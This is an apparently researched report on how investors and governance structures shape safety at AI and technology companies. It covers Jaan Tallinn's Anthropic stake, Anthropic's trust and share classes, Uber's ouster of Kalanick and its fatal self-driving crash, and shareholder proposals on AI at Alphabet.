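In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. Tallinn was disappointed and told Semafor that Plan A had failed.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Anthropic said in a statement that it was helpful that people were beginning to debate ways of making AI safer. This response was courteous to a shareholder who thought the technology might kill everyone, but it did not commit the company to anything.

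The letter is nevertheless the clearest case of Tallinn publicly asking, on a known date, for something that would have slowed Anthropic down. It is an imperfect test of his influence as an investor because it addressed a whole industry. Anthropic declined to sign even though signing would not have obliged it to pause alone, a step that a company could reasonably think would give the lead to less careful rivals.

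Despite his disappointment, Tallinn still called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen. He praised its support for government oversight and its "Constitutional AI" method, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be working on systems this dangerous, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power that developers could use to train new ones.

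By 2026 he was even more pessimistic. He said on the *Manifold* podcast that individual shareholders had less say as Anthropic grew, according to ERR. Later that year he told the BBC that he expected human extinction in the next few years if governments did not act, as Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* reports. He called for a global moratorium on training new models, during which people could keep using existing ones. He now looks to governments for what he once hoped to get from founders. One of the few encouraging steps he could point to, according to ERR, was that the Trump administration had stopped the release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, though few shareholders would welcome that.

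In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safeguards, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. These measures gave up some speed and were closer to what Tallinn had wanted in 2023 than anything Anthropic did that year. But no evidence links the delay to a request from Tallinn. It came after the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a warning that reached tens of millions of people, and after Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace.

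### What the stake is worth

Forbes, as cited by CzechCrunch, estimates that Tallinn invested about $60 million in Anthropic over the two rounds and still owns 1.15% of the company. Forbes valued his stake at $15.6 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, about 260 times his estimated investment. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the stake was worth about $18.3 billion.

The 1.15% figure for Tallinn's stake is less certain than the multiple. If 1.15% of Anthropic is worth $15.6 billion, the whole company is worth $1.36 trillion, but NDTV Profit puts it at about $1.5 trillion at the offering price. The two calculations may count staff options and other unissued shares differently. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) notes that estimates of Tallinn's holding differ by billions of euros.

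Tallinn's investment also grew far less than Anthropic's valuation, which rose about 2,400-fold, from $623 million to $1.5 trillion. Part of his money went in at the higher 2022 price, and later rounds had heavily diluted his firm's stake, as he told Äripäev. He has done about as well financially as an early investor could hope to, but he holds only roughly 1% of the company.

### Does the money make him less willing to object?

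On Forbes's figures, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would now cost Tallinn about $156 million. That is close to the total he has given to AI safety, which is about $170 million according to his own published list. This could affect his judgement even if he isn't greedy. People find it easy to believe that the company they own shares in is the responsible one, and an investor who plans to give the money away can regard a high share price as good for safety.

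Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before he would have earned the right to keep any of his equity. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This probably made his warning more convincing. Tallinn has been saying similar things for longer, but because he is an investor, listeners can always wonder what he leaves out.

His public record gives little sign that the stake has silenced him. He has called for a moratorium that would presumably hurt Anthropic's business, and he has welcomed a government decision to hold back one of its products. But he usually criticizes the industry or governments, and he still describes Anthropic as better than its rivals. That may be his honest opinion. A conflict of interest would mainly show up in private, when an investor decides not to make a specific complaint to the chief executive, and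 outsiders can't observe that.

Tallinn's associates answer that the returns will pay for safety work. Rauno Miljand, who manages Tallinn's investment firm, Metaplanet, says he has been working out how to use the proceeds for humanity's benefit. A tenth of the stake would be worth $1.56 billion at the offering price, about nine times everything Tallinn has given to AI safety so far. On this view, the investment could be justified even if Tallinn never influenced a decision at Anthropic, provided that the research he funds does more good than his $60 million did harm.

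That is a different justification from displacement, and it has its own weakness. Charities that expect money from Anthropic shares will have larger budgets if the company grows quickly. Their staff may hesitate to criticise it, so the donations could spread Tallinn's conflict of interest to the people best placed to check the company's claims. Selling the shares early and donating the cash would reduce this problem, but the investor would lose any influence the shares still provide. Karnofsky has mentioned the voting rights as one reason his wife does not plan to sell all of hers.

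Miljand told the Wall Street Journal that he and Tallinn would have reason to celebrate even if Anthropic's value fell to zero. That would probably mean that nobody had reached superhuman AI and that humanity had gained a few more years. But Anthropic could also fail because a less careful competitor overtook it, in which case Tallinn would lose both his investment and the safer laboratory.

Early shareholders cannot sell their shares for some months after the listing. Tallinn has not yet announced what he will do with the money once he can sell.

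## Anthropic's trust, its large investors and the 2026 stock market listing

Jaan Tallinn's stake of about 1% gives him very little say over Anthropic. In 2023 the company gave the job of guarding its mission to a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, its founders took a majority of the ordinary votes, so outside shareholders can't outvote them to demand either more safety or more profit.

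When Anthropic announced the trust, it explained that directors have good reason to put shareholders' financial interests first, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Directors of a public benefit corporation may also weigh the public's interests, it said, but the public can't make them do so. Anthropic therefore wanted a shareholder that could choose directors but had nothing to gain from the share price.

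### The trust as Anthropic designed it

The investment documents for Anthropic's first round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. The early investors therefore accepted from the start that people with no financial stake in the company would choose part of its board.

In 2023 Anthropic turned the committee into the Long-Term Benefit Trust and created a class of stock, Class T, that only the trust holds. Class T lets the trust elect and remove some directors. The number of directors it could elect was to rise over time and as the company raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. In late 2023 the trust could fill one seat in five.

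The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five. Anthropic must also notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. It calls these rights "protective provisions", but they are weaker than the vetoes that venture investors usually get under that name, because they require only notice.

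The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to an Anthropic spokesperson in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reads the 2026 prospectus the same way. The trust can still bring about his dismissal through the board, which has the power to dismiss him, by replacing directors with people willing to do so. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's happening there, while Anthropic's general counsel was assuring investors of the opposite.

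Anthropic also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow along with the trust's power. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said that such things rarely work on the first try. Commentators warned that a few companies might supply much of the majority, because Amazon and Google were becoming very large shareholders. They also warned that an activist investor could buy enough shares to reach the threshold, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell once the price had risen.

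### Whom the trust has chosen

Two of the first trustees had worked directly on the risks of advanced technology: Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Both had left by October 2025. The other original trustees ran charities or, in one case, an organisation that supports effective altruist projects. The trustees in 2026 included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Neil Buddy Shah, who led a global health charity when the trust began, was chair.

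The trust's first choice as a director was Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data software company Confluent, who joined the board in 2024. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, names three other outside directors:

- Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, who is the lead independent director
- Chris Liddell, an official in Donald Trump's first White House
- Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis

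The trust elects four of the seven directors. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the other three seats, so the trust must have elected at least two of Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and probably all three.

These are experienced managers, much like the people Microsoft wanted for OpenAI's board after November 2023. None of them comes from AI safety, unlike Luke Muehlhauser, who Tallinn argued should have a seat. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan at least has useful experience for the job, because he runs a company that must prove to regulators that its products are safe before it can sell them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its record so far supports him.

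The directors also don't have to be as free of financial interest as the trustees. A charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, according to Financial Express. The charity would keep any gain, but a director may still care about that gain.

### The five classes of share

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026 and published a version in October. The prospectus describes five classes of common stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

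| Class | Held by | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, with some legal exceptions | Yes |
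| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

"General matters" include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Neither dilution nor selling their own shares changes the founders' 50.1%.

The seven members of Founder LLC decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them control it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member. A founder loses membership by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, and can also lose it for misconduct or another "cause". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the Class F share begins to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain.

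After that the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once. Most large American companies have abandoned this arrangement because it also makes directors slower to respond to ordinary shareholders.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on board independence. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

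Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had first set, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. The offering raised $81.3 billion, including nearly $2 billion for shares sold by the seven founders, or about $280 million each. Six technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Buyers may still have paid less than they would have for the same company with ordinary voting rights, but nobody can observe that price.

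### A vote against the founders

Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fall behind. The founders oppose the proposal, and every other shareholder supports it.

Outsiders hold less than the 49.9% of votes that belong to Class A, because the founders own Class A shares too. Financial Express reports that each founder's personal shares carried 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, which makes 11.2% for all seven. The second column below shows what would happen if the Class F share did not exist.

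| Votes | As the company is | If only Class A voted |
|---|---|---|
| Class F share | 50.1% | – |
| Founders' own Class A shares | 11.2% | 22.4% |
| Everyone else's Class A shares | 38.7% | 77.6% |

The founders defeat the proposal by 61.3% to 38.7%. Without the Class F share, they would lose by more than three to one.

Four of the seven founders can outvote everybody else. If the other three join the outside shareholders in backing a proposal, their personal votes raise its support to 43.5%. The four still control the Class F share and, with their own stock, cast 56.5%. All seven together own only about 10% of the company, by the estimate in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic warns buyers in the prospectus that they can't change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

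Even a winning shareholder proposal would not achieve much, since such proposals are usually not binding in the United States. But a large vote in favour can embarrass managers, and an unusually high share of the outside votes might still do so here.

### How founders and employees might overrule the trust

The trust has a four-to-three majority on the board, and Mowshowitz notes that one of its four seats has more complicated rules than the others. He also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

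Employees' Class E shares probably provide the means to set the trust aside, since their votes cover only limited matters and it would make sense for the trust's powers to be one of them. If so, the people who can set it aside have changed since 2023. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which almost never vote, and an activist who bought Class A shares would be outvoted by the founders' 50.1%. There is now much less reason to worry that outsiders could buy enough stock to abolish the trust, but insiders may now be able to do it.

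It is unclear how large a majority of the employees' votes the founders would need, and whether any other class must agree. "Overrule" could also mean anything from reversing the trust's choice of one director, which would leave the rest of the arrangement in place, to cancelling the Class T share, which would end the trust's influence permanently.

The power might be used in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the directors gave way once the staff backed Sam Altman. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and the other founders objected, he would presumably appeal to Anthropic's staff too. They might be able to win by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's employees did.

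The design includes one safeguard against employees voting for their own financial gain. Mowshowitz says Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity. An employee who has given shares away no longer profits personally if their price rises, but may still want the chosen charity to receive as much as possible. Those who gave the most stock would have the most votes, and many of them are early employees with strong loyalties to the founders.

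### What the large investors can still do

The 2023 design gave investors in the Series C and later rounds their own board seat. The arrangements after the listing do not include that seat. Class F and Class A holders instead jointly elect all three directors outside the trust's control, which lets the founders choose all three alone. Google and Amazon each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion but have almost no voting power. This is a much tighter limit on their influence than the British regulator described earlier, when it took the view that Google had not gained material influence.

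Google still has some control over Anthropic's future funding. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that in April Google committed up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion payable immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. An investor seeking a return has more reason to choose commercial milestones than safety tests.

A single investor's threat to sit out the next funding round is weak in any case, because Anthropic has so much cash. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing and the private sale added roughly $105 billion.

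Computing contracts are a more serious source of pressure. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computers and the buildings and power they need. According to the Wall Street Journal, the draft prospectus included $111 billion for Google's cloud service, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, which Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage". Of its total commitments, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion a quarter.

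A long pause would leave those bills unchanged while revenue growth slowed. Anthropic's cash would cover them for a while, but the founders must plan for the years after that. No voting structure can protect them from this pressure, because it comes from contracts they signed and exists even if nobody at Google or Amazon asks them to hurry.

Small shareholders have fewer options. The restriction on selling lasts up to 180 days for most existing holders and up to a year for those with more than 0.5%. Tallinn's stake appears large enough to fall under the longer limit. Until the restriction ends, he can't sell his shares or win a vote, so his influence depends on whether Anthropic's leaders choose to listen to him.

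### Protection from investors and the case against it

Anthropic's defenders can point to choices that have cost it money. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises a list that Dario Amodei gave in reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. It includes support for a California safety law, very strict filtering of biological questions, the delay of the Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic also says in its filing that it has not developed image and video generators because it wants the computing power for research and safety. Ordinary shareholders could reasonably have objected to any of these choices. Under the new structure their objections can't succeed, and Anthropic has warned them that it may act against their financial interests.

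Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, although he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The argument is also strongest when investors are the ones pushing for speed, but Anthropic's founders have ambitious plans of their own. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the business plan is to have Claude help build its successors, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it can't.

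A structure that protects the founders from impatient investors also protects them from investors who think the company is moving too fast. A pension fund with that worry could not elect a director to argue for delay, and neither could Tallinn, even with the support of every other outside holder. They would be left with informal access, which Tallinn has found disappointing at every company he has backed. The trust could still act on the same worries, but its members answer to one another, and shareholders have no say in choosing them.

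The seven founders also have a lot in common. They left OpenAI together, and each held stock worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces the temptation of personal gain, but they could all misjudge a danger in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that the interests of the trust, the founders and other shareholders may differ. The structure seems much better at resisting outside pressure than at correcting a mistake the founders share.

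### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models and, in its own words, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, published in the newsletter itbb, reports that Anthropic employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses passing the Sirens.

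In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement accusing the company of building trust on promises it later abandoned. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, among the signatories. Some of the other signatories want AI to advance faster.

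A respectable argument for the change is again that a company that pauses alone lets its rivals take the lead. Anthropic now says that the industry should slow down together. But it could have made the same argument in 2023, when it chose to bind itself instead. The pledge was useful because it gave trustees, directors and investors a definite standard to apply. Without it, they have to argue about what is prudent with founders who know far more about the models.

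The 2024 version of the policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the directors approved the revision and the trustees had a chance to comment before it took effect. The trust later had the power to elect four of the seven directors, but the pledge was still gone in November. The trustees may have agreed with the founders, or disagreed but decided the matter was not worth a fight over the board. Only a trustee's account or the board's minutes could show which.

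Investors stood to gain from the revision, since a pause would have delayed new products shortly before a possible listing. But the founders had the same motive, and they also faced competitors who had made no promise to pause. Commercial pressure could easily have produced the revision without any investor asking for it.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Anthropic sued the government to overturn its designation as a supply-chain risk.

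This is the better of the two cases for Anthropic's defenders. The company gave up business, and risked losing more, to keep limits on how others could use its technology. Amodei counts the clash among its costly decisions. But the clash came before the listing, so the founders managed it without the Class F share. It is evidence that they were willing to resist a powerful customer, but not that they needed 50.1% of the votes to do so.

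Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell computing services to the American military, so they had their own reasons to want a quick settlement. If any investors pressed Anthropic to give in, they failed, since the company went to court.

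## Uber: from quiet advice to the removal of a chief executive

Investors in the ride-hailing company Uber tried several kinds of pressure within a year. Two early backers gave up on private advice and criticised the company in public. Larger investors then demanded that the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign, and one of them sued him. Their complaints were about workplace conduct and legal scandals, not accidents, so the case is better evidence of their power than of their concern for safety. But Uber was also testing self-driving cars on public roads, and nine months after Kalanick resigned, one of them killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators later published a detailed account of how the unit responsible had handled risk.

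### The Kapors' open letter

On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post about sexual harassment at the company and the managers who had ignored her complaints. Four days later, as Fortune (2017) reported, the venture capitalists Mitch Kapor and Freada Kapor Klein publicly criticised Uber's culture. The couple had been investors since 2010.

The Kapor Center's *An Open Letter to The Uber Board and Investors* describes the Kapors' earlier attempts to influence the company. Kapor Klein gave a talk on hidden bias at Uber in early 2015. Senior managers had asked both Kapors for advice, mostly about diversity, as recently as the weekend before the letter. Whenever Uber came under public criticism, the Kapors offered suggestions and supported the company publicly, hoping that its leaders would make real changes. They now felt they had "hit a dead end in trying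 to influence the company quietly from the inside".

Jaan Tallinn relied on similar informal access at the AI laboratories, but he knew the founders. Kalanick had never asked the Kapors for advice, and the managers who did could not overrule him. The couple's public support may also have weakened their private advice, because Uber benefited from their good name whether or not it took the advice.

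They also objected to the way Uber was investigating Fowler's allegations. The day after her post, Uber had hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm, Covington & Burling. The Kapors pointed out that Holder had already worked for Uber, and that one of its directors and its head of human resources were to join him. They predicted that such a group would not produce tough recommendations, but they were wrong. The first of the firm's recommendations, which Uber released in June 2017, was to "review and reallocate the responsibilities of Travis Kalanick". Six days after the Kapors' letter, Uber's board had set up a special committee to oversee the inquiry, but Fowler's post alone could explain that.

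The Kapors had also asked why Uber's other investors were silent, but the larger ones did not join them in public. In mid-June, Michigan Public (2017) still singled out Kapor Klein among Uber's investors for how she had spoken up.

### Why supervoting shares did not protect Kalanick

Founders' shares at Uber carried ten times the votes of ordinary shares, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick resigns following investor pressure*. Kalanick's 10% of the stock gave him only about 16% of the votes, according to the *Verified Complaint* (2017) that the venture firm Benchmark filed when it later sued him. He would have had about 53% if he had been the only person with founders' shares, so other early shareholders must also have had extra votes. Benchmark, which first invested in 2011, held 13% of the stock and 20% of the votes, so it could outvote him.

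The board gave Kalanick better protection. A voting agreement among the main shareholders determined who could choose each director, and in June 2016 they changed it in his favour.

| Who chose the director | Seats before June 2016 | Seats afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1 | 1 |
| TPG, another investment firm | 1 | 1 |
| Expa-1, represented by co-founder Garrett Camp | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody (the chief executive's own seat) | 1 | 1 |
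| Holders of a majority of the Class B shares | 4 | 4 |
| Kalanick personally | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 11 |

Kalanick owned about 35% of the Class B shares and, according to Benchmark, he and his allies controlled a majority of them. They could therefore fill seven of the eleven board seats, and he held an eighth as chief executive.

Benchmark consented to the change, which it believed would have failed without its votes. It therefore had roughly the veto that a safety-motivated investor would want. It later claimed that Kalanick had obtained its consent fraudulently by concealing several scandals. These included the harassment, a tool called Greyball that Uber used to deceive officials in cities that resisted its service, and executives' handling of the medical records of a passenger whom an Uber driver had raped in India.

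Benchmark was trying to prove fraud, so it had a reason to stress how little it knew. But its partner Bill Gurley sat on Uber's board and was in regular contact with Kalanick. If even he learned of these things only when they became public, a board seat is a poor way to find out how a company's managers behave, let alone how its engineers treat a hazard.

### Five investors and one day's notice

By the middle of June Kalanick had announced a leave of absence. According to a New York Times account in the Deccan Herald, he kept working by phone and pressed another director, who had made a sexist remark at a staff meeting, to resign. Gurley decided that Uber's promises of change were not enough if Kalanick stayed. He and his partners recruited other investors in a campaign that, according to TechCentral, lasted several weeks.

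On 20 June two Benchmark partners took a letter to Kalanick's hotel in Chicago. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduces the text. Benchmark wrote on behalf of itself, First Round Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lowercase Capital and Fidelity, which together held about 40% of the votes and 28% of the stock. They had four demands:

- Kalanick must resign immediately and permanently.
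- He must give two of the three board seats he controlled to independent directors.
- He must support a search for his successor led by the board, with representatives of senior management and of the drivers taking part.
- Uber must hire an experienced chief financial officer.

According to Isaac's *Inside Travis Kalanick's resignation as Uber CEO*, the investors wanted Kalanick's resignation by the end of the day, and he resigned that day.

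The letter contained no explicit threat. But Benchmark later told the court that, in return for written promises from Kalanick, it had refrained from suing him for fraud and from joining other large shareholders in a public attempt to remove him. Some shareholders who opposed Benchmark accused it of demanding the resignation at a few hours' notice and threatening a public scandal (Nusca, 2017, *Read the Letter Uber Shareholders Sent Benchmark Asking the Firm to Step*).

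The five investors probably could not have removed Kalanick by themselves. SiliconANGLE (2017) said they would have needed the support of Camp and of Ryan Graves, Uber's first employee, and that at least one of the two had likely agreed. Kalanick might have won a vote, but a public fight with Uber's main investors would have hurt the value of their shares and of his own, which made up about a tenth of a company worth roughly $70 billion. He said he accepted their request so that Uber could "go back to building rather than be distracted with another fight". Uber's investors prepared much better than OpenAI's directors, who had more legal power and could dismiss Sam Altman but had not won over investors or staff.

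Uber is a far clearer case of investor influence than anything at DeepMind or Anthropic. The investors made their request in writing, Kalanick resigned within hours, and he gave their request as the reason. They also had a strong financial motive. Benchmark had put $12 million into Uber, and Kalanick's lawyers valued its stake at more than $7 billion that August, according to Fortune (2017). Uber restricted transfers of its shares, so a dissatisfied investor could not easily sell and had more reason to argue.

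### The lawsuit and the change in voting rights

Two days after resigning, Kalanick appointed himself to one of the three seats he controlled. He had promised to fill the other two with independent directors approved by all but one of the existing directors, but he did not sign the amended voting agreement that would have made the promise binding. On 10 August Benchmark sued him in Delaware, asking the court to abolish the three seats and remove him from the board. His lawyers answered that the dispute belonged in arbitration.

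The next day the opposing shareholders published their letter asking Benchmark to give up its own board seat. Benchmark then wrote to Uber's employees to explain itself. *Read Benchmark's Letter to Uber Employees Explaining Why It's Suing Former CEO* (Marinova, 2017) suggests that the better question was why Benchmark hadn't acted sooner.

Later that year the board reached a compromise, which Axios' *Uber board splits difference with Travis Kalanick* (2017) describes. The compromise ended supervoting rights, so every share now carried one vote. It also enlarged the board and required Kalanick to get the support of most of the independent directors before he could become chairman or return as chief executive. The change in voting rights probably reduced Benchmark's share of the votes as well as Kalanick's. Over 90% of employees gained no votes from it, because they held stock units without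 voting rights.

### The self-driving unit after Kalanick

Kalanick had called self-driving cars "existential" for Uber, and the unit developing them, the Advanced Technologies Group, came to employ more than 1,000 people. The five investors referred to the unit only indirectly, by mentioning a lawsuit in which Waymo, Google's former self-driving division, accused Uber of using stolen trade secrets. Covington & Burling's inquiry covered the workplace and diversity, and neither the investors nor the firm's lawyers were asking whether the test cars were safe.

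On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of those cars, a modified Volvo, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the category, it erased the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators for that.

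About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. Uber relied on the operator to take over, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

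Volvo had fitted the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off during tests because their radar might interfere with Uber's. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, later repeated the conditions with a standard Volvo of the same model and a moving dummy. The standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further factors.

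Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. In Tempe, 16 supervisors were responsible for 254 operators. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, so it knew about this hazard before the crash. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the crash, who had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had also never tested her for drugs, although its policy required it, and did not test her after the crash.

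Until the autumn of 2017 each test car carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording unusual events on a laptop. In September and October, about three months after Kalanick resigned, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said a new tablet had made the recording easier and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two safety drivers, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's choice reveals its safety culture, because the company gave up a safeguard in order to test more.

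It is unclear whether Uber's new leaders knew about the decision. Nine months is also a short time to change the habits of a unit that size, especially while the board was fighting over control. Still, the investors replaced a leader when the value of their shares was at stake, and that did not by itself fix safety practice in the self-driving unit. None of the four demands in their letter gave anyone a particular reason to look at the operators in Tempe.

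### What Uber changed after the crash

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber reviewed its own practices and commissioned an outside review. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that detected when operators looked away from the road for several seconds, warned them and alerted their supervisors. It had also created a separate safety department under an experienced manager and let any employee in the unit request a halt to testing over a safety concern.

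The new software allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, kept track of their past positions, and braked hard even when that could only reduce the force of a crash. In Uber's simulation of the accident, it started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber also now left Volvo's emergency braking on, having changed the frequency of its own radar to stop the interference. It could presumably have tried that change before the crash.

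These changes set back Uber's testing. The company lost nine months on the road and then tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45 in Tempe. The NTSB concluded that the changes had only begun to address the problems, and Uber did not expect to have its full safety management system in place until 2024. Kalanick might have resisted the outside review that his successor accepted, so the investors may deserve some indirect credit. But a death, a suspended permit and a federal investigation are enough to explain why Uber acted, and there is no public record of an investor asking for the changes.

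## Shareholders of listed technology companies and AI risk

Five investors with about 40% of the votes forced out Uber's chief executive in a day. In a listed technology company, by contrast, the votes that founders don't hold are spread over thousands of shareholders, and most institutions own a tiny fraction. They can sell their shares, but this hardly affects the company. Those who would rather raise their concerns usually start by asking for a meeting. If managers refuse, an American shareholder can put a request to a shareholder vote at the annual meeting. Investors have done this over AI at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, and the American securities regulator now proposes to repeal the rule that allows it.

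### How a shareholder proposal works

Before each annual meeting, a company sends its shareholders a *proxy statement*, which describes the items on the ballot, and a card for voting without attending. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets a shareholder who meets certain conditions require the company to include a proposal in both. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains that this spares the proponent from preparing and distributing separate documents. Even if a proposal wins a majority, it usually isn't binding, and the board decides how to respond.

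A company can exclude a shareholder proposal from its proxy statement on any of 13 grounds, but has to justify doing so, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). One ground is that the proposal would "micromanage" the business, which helps explain why proponents mostly ask for reports. A company could exclude a proposal to delay a particular AI model much more easily than one asking how the board oversees such models.

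A company can also exclude a proposal that won little support in earlier years. A proposal needs 5% of the vote to return after one attempt, 15% after two and 25% after three. The SEC raised these thresholds in 2020 from 3%, 6% and 10%.

A proposal can also be useful before anyone votes on it. The proponent can offer to withdraw it in exchange for a concession, which the company may prefer to a public argument. The SEC says the rule gives proponents more leverage in negotiations, although it counts this as a reason for repeal. Private bargains leave little public record, so proposals may achieve more than the published votes suggest. Outsiders also can't check proponents' claims to have won concessions in private.

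### Alphabet and government use of its AI

For the June 2026 meeting of Google's parent company, Alphabet, the investment firm Zevin Asset Management led a proposal on how governments use Google's cloud and AI services. The proposal asked for a report on whether gaps in the company's oversight could allow "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting", according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026). It cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. The investors wanted to know whether Google can see how government customers use its technology, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. They became more worried in 2025, when Google dropped a pledge not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance technology.

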